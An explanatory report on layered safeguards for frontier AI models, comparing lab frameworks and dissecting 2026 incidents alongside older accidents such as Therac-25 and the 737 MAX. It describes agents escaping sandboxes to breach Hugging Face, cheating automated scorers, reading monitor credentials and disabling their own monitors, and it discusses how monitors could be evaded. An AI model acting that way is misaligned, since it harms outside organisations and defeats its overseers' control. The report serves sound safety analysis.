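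For its largest reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and for employees' use of Codex, OpenAI skips the detectors and sends everything to the reviewing model, so a detector can't miss something where the danger is greatest. The reviewing model checks the agent's work only at the end of each turn or when the agent summarises its earlier work, so an agent could do a lot of damage during a long turn. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

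OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the monitor detected suspicious behaviour in a simulation of that attack. This is good evidence that the monitor would catch a similar attack, but weaker evidence that it would catch a kind nobody has seen.

### Where OpenAI's layers depend on each other

AI models do much of the work in several of OpenAI's layers. They review other models, investigate alarms and attack the sandbox to find holes in it. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It argues that the safeguards will then improve as fast as the models they guard.

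This argument is strong on speed and skill. People cannot read everything that 10,000 agents write, and a sandbox that has to hold the strongest available models should be tested against a team of those models. But the experiments on shared errors by Kim, Goel and their colleagues suggest that a monitor will often make the same mistakes as the model it watches. The sandbox test also assumes that the attacking models try their hardest. A misaligned model might find a hole and not report it, so failed alignment could weaken the sandbox too.

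OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, reflects a similar link. It has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests and by monitors that read its reasoning. In the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. At that level, a developer would lose the monitor and much of its alignment evidence for the same reason, and would have to depend on the sandbox, filters and access limits.

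The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, a far lower bar than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has to write down why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. For Porter, those changes might include Larkfield giving the agent a new tool or users finding a way to split payments into smaller ones.

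OpenAI has fewer defences against manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. It considers its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. It therefore relies mainly on one kind of safeguard for this risk, which acts only once the model is in use.

### The safety-case guidelines

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

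The first group is about what training rewards. A coding model can earn a reward by altering the test that checks its program, and each success teaches it to cheat. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to clean the training tasks, and adjusting the automated graders to penalise cheating. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which they would block further progress.

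Some of the guidelines stop one safeguard from damaging another. Suppose a grader sees Porter's written reasoning and lowers its reward whenever Porter writes that it plans to cheat. Porter could learn to stop cheating, or it could learn to cheat without writing the plan down, in which case alignment training would have made the plan invisible to the monitor. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning. It also recommends storing records of the agents' work where nobody can alter them, so that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox cannot erase the evidence.

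IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the operational guidelines. Several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be judged on its safety in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, because its faults could otherwise spread to its successors.

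Giving several managers a veto is better than giving one to a single manager, since a dangerous run goes ahead only if every manager fails to object. But the managers work for the same company and read the same document, so a mistake in it could mislead all of them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI still has to argue separately that a finished model is safe to use.

### Combining evidence about goals and abilities

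In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 could act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and also that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not consider these two points sufficient, so it examined the most plausible routes to harm separately. These included the model doing deliberately poor safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to an outside computer. For each route, Anthropic asked what would stop the model. Monitoring, security and the difficulty of the task gave further protection on some routes.

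This improves on Larkfield's single test, because if one point is wrong, the other might still hold. A model with bad goals, for example, might lack the ability to act on them. However, the two points are not fully independent. Suppose Anthropic thought each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 per cent. But a model that deliberately performed badly on capability tests would probably also be hiding its goals. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the model was doing both, the chance that both points were wrong would be at least 5 per cent. The route-by-route analysis is therefore valuable mainly where a safeguard would work against a model that is both capable and deceptive.

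Google DeepMind makes the same division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of AI that matches human abilities. The paper describes two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to build an aligned model, using training that holds up in unfamiliar situations and "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. The second is to limit the damage if the first fails, by restricting the model's access and monitoring what it does, much as a bank would with an employee who might steal.

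The second line is useful because it does not depend on the first succeeding. A separate system that checks Porter's payments would still work if safety training had given Porter the wrong goals. But amplified oversight and monitoring can both involve one AI system judging another's output. If Google used similar models for both, the monitor could miss an error in use that the overseer had also missed in training.

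In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind uses these defences in sequence. It first tests whether a model is good enough at stealth, and at understanding its own situation, to undermine human control. If it isn't, the company relies on that inability. If the model reaches the first threshold for these skills, automated monitoring of its written reasoning may be enough. For models that can evade such a monitor, the framework has no settled safeguards and leaves them to further research.

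### Thresholds at xAI and Meta

Some companies make a release depend on a test score. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said it would accept the risk of loss of control if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The company planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

MASK separates lying from being mistaken. It first uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes. It then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as acting for a company that wants to hide a product fault. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, so an honest but ignorant model can do well.

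Grok 4, an xAI model, lied 43 per cent of the time in the test, below the 50 per cent threshold, so it passed. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points, so chance variation is not the problem. A score below the threshold can show that a model lies in fewer than half of situations like those in the test, but it gives almost no information about whether the model would resist a shutdown or break out of a sandbox. A model that openly planned to escape could still get a perfect score for honesty. xAI gave no theory connecting the score to loss of control, and it is hard to see why 50 per cent should separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

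Honesty matters for safety because people supervise a model partly by asking it what it has done. A much stricter honesty threshold could be one part of a safety case, alongside separate evidence about the model's abilities and the controls around it.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) instead starts from catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta stops developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to cause one of these catastrophes, and keeps it inside the company if it would only make causing one significantly easier. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts among the industry's constructive attempts.

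The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what other tools are available. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline for comparison can rise with each release. If each new model made an attack 10 per cent easier than the last, no single release would look like a large change, but after ten the attack would be about 2.6 times as easy. OpenAI avoids this in its second tier for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model with the tools people had in 2021.

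A threshold also protects people only if the company stops when a model crosses it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some made the promise depend on what their competitors do.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a company keeps the weights private, every request passes through its own computers, where it can apply filters, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines without these controls, so three of OpenAI's four layers are gone unless the user rebuilds them.

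Safety training stays in the downloaded model, but users can remove it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2-Chat with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Their largest modified model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on one of their tests.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described how much the safety of its service depends on controls outside the model. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. It rated the model much safer when combined with the company's risk control system, which looks for suspicious words and then has a second model review the conversation. People who download R1 get the model without this system. DeepSeek advises them to add similar controls, but people who want to use the model for crime have no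 reason to do so.

A developer of open-weight models therefore has to rely mostly on what the model cannot do even after someone has tried to make it more dangerous. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. Outside experts reviewed the method. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the biological abilities of open models already available for download, a comparison that can change over time.

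This was a much better test of inability than asking the released model dangerous questions, because its result did not depend on the model's refusals. But it covered only the training methods available in 2025.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected by changes after training could withstand. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, as the Frontier Model Forum warned.

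### Who checks the documents

The companies' documents differ in age and purpose, so this section compares how the companies argue, not how safe their current models are.

| Developer and document | Main claim | What supports it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, account of its four layers (2026) | The combined protections are sufficient at each stage | Alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring | Internal advisers, a board committee and four outside assessors |
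| Anthropic, sabotage report (2025) | The risk is very low but not negligible | Evidence about goals, limits on ability and safeguards on each route | An internal review team and METR |
| Google DeepMind, framework (2025) | The model cannot undermine control, or a monitor would catch it | Capability tests, then monitoring | Internal reviewers, with outside tests of some models |
| xAI, framework (2025) | The risk of loss of control is acceptable | A score on one honesty test | xAI |
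| Meta, framework (2025) | The model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe | Capability tests and limits on release | Meta's managers, with advice from outside experts |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss tests (2025) | The model stays below "High" even after hostile training | Tests of inability | Internal advisers, with outside experts on the method |

According to OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. The four outside firms started work under agreements signed in November 2026. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro reports, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests.

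Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims about subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because seeing no attempts at subversion is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed them.

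According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was the same access as employees.

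Outsiders also grade companies on what they publish. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that no company got an A in any area. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last and replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey.

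Mistral has a point, because a grader who looks for filters and monitoring run by the developer will find fewer of them at a company that gives its weights away. But the absence of those safeguards is also a real difference in protection. The grades cannot show whether a company does what it has written. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that a strong score for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave or resist attacks in a particular setting. Larkfield could earn a good grade by publishing a long and honest account of Porter's filter, including the plan for when it fails, and a hole in the filter would not change that grade.

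## Incidents at AI companies in which one barrier carried the load

A safeguard can have a flaw that nobody knows about until a model gets past it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, another OpenAI model got past the barriers around its training, but this time a monitor detected it within minutes. OpenAI has published enough about both cases for outsiders to compare them.

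### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal research model caused most of the harm. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because the filters would have hidden how well the models could hack. The agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI uses in its products: instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

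Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also did not have its monitors for misaligned behaviour running in these tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. The missing monitors are harder to justify than the missing filters. A monitor that only raises alarms does not stop a model from hacking, so OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the measurement.

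Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox. Each agent worked in its own closed container with no direct internet connection. But the agents needed software packages to do their work, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that fetched packages from outside. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives their main figures. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through the package service, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

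The agents had 1,200 separate sandboxes, but all depended on the same service. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out by itself, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 per cent, and on average about one would get out. But once agents can leave each other messages, a single discovery is enough for all 1,200 to get out.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

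| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | An internal team notices forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm about agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alarm follows a crash of the package service | Staff take the service offline, rebuild it and block the flaws they have found |
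| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not connect the agents with an outside attack until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face catches and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raises an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff link the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

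The alarm came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the escape on 8 July and six days after the breach had ended. The agents triggered it through their activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

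The security tool worked on 27 June and the staff who investigated found the right test, but the failure was the decision to let that test continue. Staff expect to see hacking in a hacking test, so they may mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realize how much the agents were communicating. Their repair fixed the known flaws but kept the same service as the agents' link to the outside. The agents found another way through within about a day of the tests resuming.

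The leaks may also have weakened the model's alignment. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when this helped them finish a task. This probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A flaw in the sandbox could therefore train a model to look for other flaws, so the sandbox and the training are not independent layers.

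The agents tried to get out of the sandbox more often when they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 were never solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. If OpenAI had used only tasks that its models could solve, the agents would probably have made far fewer attempts to get out, and the same weak sandbox could have built up a good safety record.

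OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the answers online. The investigators put more weight on the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the full findings. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheated answers. If this is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking out.

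### What the missing layers would have done

After the breach, OpenAI tested some of the missing protections. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. The model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack record OpenAI checked.

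These results suggest that testing without the product's protections mattered a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction would not necessarily have prevented the breach. If it had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent's discovery could help all the others.

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity. In the replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the attack. The replay is good evidence that the activity was detectable, and that leaving out monitoring therefore had serious consequences.

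Testing a monitor on recorded agents gives weaker evidence than a live test because recorded agents cannot react. An agent that noticed a monitor might hide its plans, work more slowly or attack the monitor. The research model was also easy to monitor because its reasoning openly described its attempts to deceive the automated graders.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying the attack, so it knew what the system needed to catch. A more informative test would use new attacks that outsiders invented and kept secret until the trial. Diario TI points out that OpenAI produced the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation of it.

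A replay also ends when the alarm sounds, so it cannot show whether tired or busy staff would have believed the alarm and stopped the test. On 27 June they received a genuine alarm and let the test go on. A replay of one attack does not show how many false alarms the same staff would have had to handle that day, either.

The result also depends on which escape the time is counted from. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' first internet access after the repair came more than 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm half an hour after that access would have given about 76 hours' warning. OpenAI claims only "more than 30 hours", so it may have counted from a later escape on the night of 9 July. In that case, the alarm would have come well over a day after agents first reached the internet.

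Even if the replay were a fair test, it would be a single test, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would pass it half the time. By the formula for repeated tests, one success gives 95 per cent confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than 95 per cent of such escapes.

### September 2026: the monitor catches an escape

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training, from an environment that should have been offline. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool produced nothing useful, the model found a misconfigured network service that passed its queries to the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot.

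This time OpenAI had a monitor and an automatic stop for the run, as well as the network barrier. The barrier failed, but the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed too, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice the July escape. The September monitor cut that to minutes because it watched the model's behaviour and did not depend on the network setting that the barrier relied on, so the fault in the barrier did not affect it. The people who received the alarm also took it seriously, unlike in June. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that they could investigate while the run was still going.

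However, the two incidents differ in more than the monitor, since the July incident involved hundreds of agents cooperating on a hacking test and the September one involved a model asking a chatbot about a blog. Nobody knows whether the September model would have done serious harm if staff had not cancelled its run. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that a second layer can speed up discovery, but weaker evidence that it prevented harm.

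The July agents took more than three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers, so a response within three hours would have been fast enough. It would be too slow for a model that needed only one hour. The automatic stop, which was meant for such a case, did not work.

After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

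### Similar failures at other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April. ITPro reports that Meta also admitted its AI systems had gone rogue, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the companies with similar cases.

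The way developers test for hacking skills was a source of danger in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A developer gives a capable model a target and encourages it to break in. If the network settings are wrong, the model may reach a real company's computers, and it may have no reliable way to tell them from the practice target. A more realistic practice target makes the two harder to tell apart. Safety training may not help much, because the model has been told that breaking in is its job.

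This is common-cause failure on a larger scale than in a single product. Companies can train their models separately and still copy each other's test designs or hire the same evaluator. If Larkfield and two rivals bought their test environments from one supplier, and the supplier left the same connection open in all three, each company would report that it had a sandbox, but all three sandboxes would depend on one setting. The supplier could also correct the mistake for everyone at once if the first company to notice it told the others.

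### Layers that agents can switch off

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports. If an agent can turn off its monitor, the monitor fails when people need it most. OpenAI did not know whether the models had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to avoid monitoring. The cause makes little difference when counting layers of protection, because the monitor stops working in either case.

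On 19 July, a few hours after the security tool raised its alarm, agents read 956 passwords and keys in OpenAI's systems, including some credentials for the tool's own sensors. An agent that had obtained such credentials earlier might have been able to interfere with the alarm. To keep a monitor independent, a developer has to store the monitor's credentials and settings where the monitored agent cannot reach them, even after it has broken out of its sandbox.

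### OpenAI's containment tests

During the pause in September, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack copies of its own research environment. It used its models with the strongest hacking skills and gave them code and configuration details. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes three kinds of weakness the agents found: escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for agents in separate tasks to communicate.

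OpenAI had already removed many connections after the Hugging Face breach, but it kept connections to some services for measurements, record-keeping and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the testing agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. Some of the connections let people monitor the experiments, so a second layer of protection can weaken the first, as Perrow and Sagan warned.

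The sandbox and the monitors worked better together. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is some of the best evidence OpenAI has published for defence in depth, because it covers an attack on two layers at once. The sandbox had many holes, but the monitors would probably have detected an agent that used one.

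The word "easily" does not rule out a route that a more patient or more capable agent could use. The result also depends on the attacking models having reported everything they found. OpenAI has fixed many of the flaws, but Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. It now includes attacks of this kind in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face breach had shown why it should not rely on a sandbox alone to contain very capable models.

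### The limits of evidence from incidents

One escape disproves the claim that a sandbox cannot fail, but estimating how often it fails is much harder because the public does not know how many times it held. Suppose two companies each report two escapes in a year, but agents tried to get out 20,000 times at the first and 40 times at the second. The first sandbox failed on 1 attempt in 10,000 and the second on 1 in 20, yet the published reports would look the same. Neither OpenAI's account of July nor its account of September gives the total number of attempts its barriers stopped.

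The known cases are also a biased sample. People learned of the July breach partly because the victim noticed and announced it, and of the September escape because a monitor caught it. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company and triggered no alarm would go unreported, so the September case can't be used to estimate how many escapes the monitor misses. A company that monitors well and discloses incidents openly may also report more of them than a careless one, so a customer can't take a clean public record as proof of safety.

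Most of the details come from the companies, which have the records and technical knowledge but also an interest in presenting a failure as unusual and already fixed. OpenAI calls the July breach an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. That description fits the scale of the attack better than the failure of the sandbox, because the agents had first reached the internet through the same package service in May, and another model got out through a different fault in September.

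Outside investigators can correct some of this bias if they have enough time and access. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on how the agents behaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, what caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address those causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

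## Accidents in other industries where the maker relied on one protection

Outsiders have studied accidents in older industries using wreckage, sworn testimony and internal documents. Their accounts of accidents involving a radiation machine, an airliner and a submersible show why the makers trusted a single protection and what they had failed to check.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with a beam of electrons or fire the electrons at a target to make X-rays, which reach deeper tissue. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as high, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received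 a massive overdose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) explain that this was becoming common, as companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more.

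AECL did its own safety analysis in 1983. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but justified neither figure. The analysis apparently covered only failures of the computer's hardware, so it provided no evidence about the software that was now protecting patients.

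Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The first patient, in Georgia, received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads in one or two doses, compared with a typical dose of about 200. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the electron beam, and the company's engineers said this was impossible.

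After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a fault in the switch that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant recommended a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL did not, and four more overdoses followed. Investigators found two software errors behind the later accidents.

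Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries. The interlocks also hid the error, so nobody noticed it until after the Therac-25 accidents. AECL had reused some of the old code, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines.

The Therac-25's warnings did little to alert operators to overdoses. The concentrated beam overloaded its radiation detectors, so they gave a low reading during an overdose. In Hamilton the display showed "no dose" each time the machine stopped, so the operator restarted it four times. Operators were used to harmless faults, and one therapist reported an average of 40 on some days. Another operator had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

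In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safe, and asked its maker, AECL, to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. AECL then added protections, including a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected unsafe radiation, so patients' lives no longer depended on finding every software error. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who was not certain that his agency had found every software problem but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results.

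The machine's users also wanted an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's quality assurance manager told them that two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them. A physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute later proposed that an independent panel analyse every new type of accelerator before hospitals used it.

Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software.

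### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

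A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a single sensor gave a false reading, and the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any unwanted movement. The civil aircraft rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe applies only to failures classified as catastrophic, so it did not cover an MCAS failure. Boeing therefore treated the pilots as the only protection needed against a false reading, but its pilot manuals did not explain MCAS before the first crash.

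Boeing had some evidence that pilots were a weak protection against an MCAS failure. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests for the safety assessment had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real failure, the false reading also shook the control column and set off misleading warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots were therefore not an independent backup for the sensor, because the fault that created the danger also made it harder for them to respond.

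Pilots could sometimes prevent a crash. The day before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same problem, and a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. But they did not report everything that had happened. As with the Therac-20, a backup had worked but the fault remained, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, an established practice that saves staff and draws on the manufacturer's knowledge. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail each time it acted. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Delegation cannot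 be the whole explanation, since the FAA has certified many aircraft with good safety records in the same way. The FAA's review was a poor check in this case because the people judging the risk depended on Boeing's account of it.

Both Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, used only one at a time. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

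### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. The hull imploded during a dive on 18 June 2023, and all five people on board died.

Owners of deep-diving submersibles usually have them "classed". To class a vessel, a classification society (a non-governmental body that sets standards for ships) reviews the plans, witnesses important tests and inspects the vessel regularly. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists nine other crewed submersibles able to reach 4,000 metres, all of which met either a classification society's rules or a military standard. OceanGate planned to have Titan classed but dropped the plan in 2018. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, thought the process would take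 too long and, according to a critic who spoke to him, called it too expensive.

OceanGate also argued in public, correctly, that classification was not enough, because a yearly inspection cannot ensure that a crew follows safe procedures on every dive. That is a reason to add continuous checks to classification, but OceanGate used them as a substitute. It fitted sensors that detected the sound of cracking in the carbon fibre and measured how the hull deformed. The company expected the hull to get noisier as it weakened, which would give it time to retire the hull. Staff considered ultrasonic and visual inspection impractical, so they had no other way to tell whether the hull was still sound.

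OceanGate's warning system gave a yellow warning after 30 cracking sounds in a dive and a red one after 50. The company had based these limits on an earlier hull and on small models, but it built the final hull by a different method. It never tested a hull of the final type to destruction, so nobody knew what one would sound like before it failed. The company did test the finished hull to the pressure at 4,200 metres, about 9 per cent deeper than the Titanic wreck. The test showed that the hull was strong enough at the time, but not how many dives it would survive.

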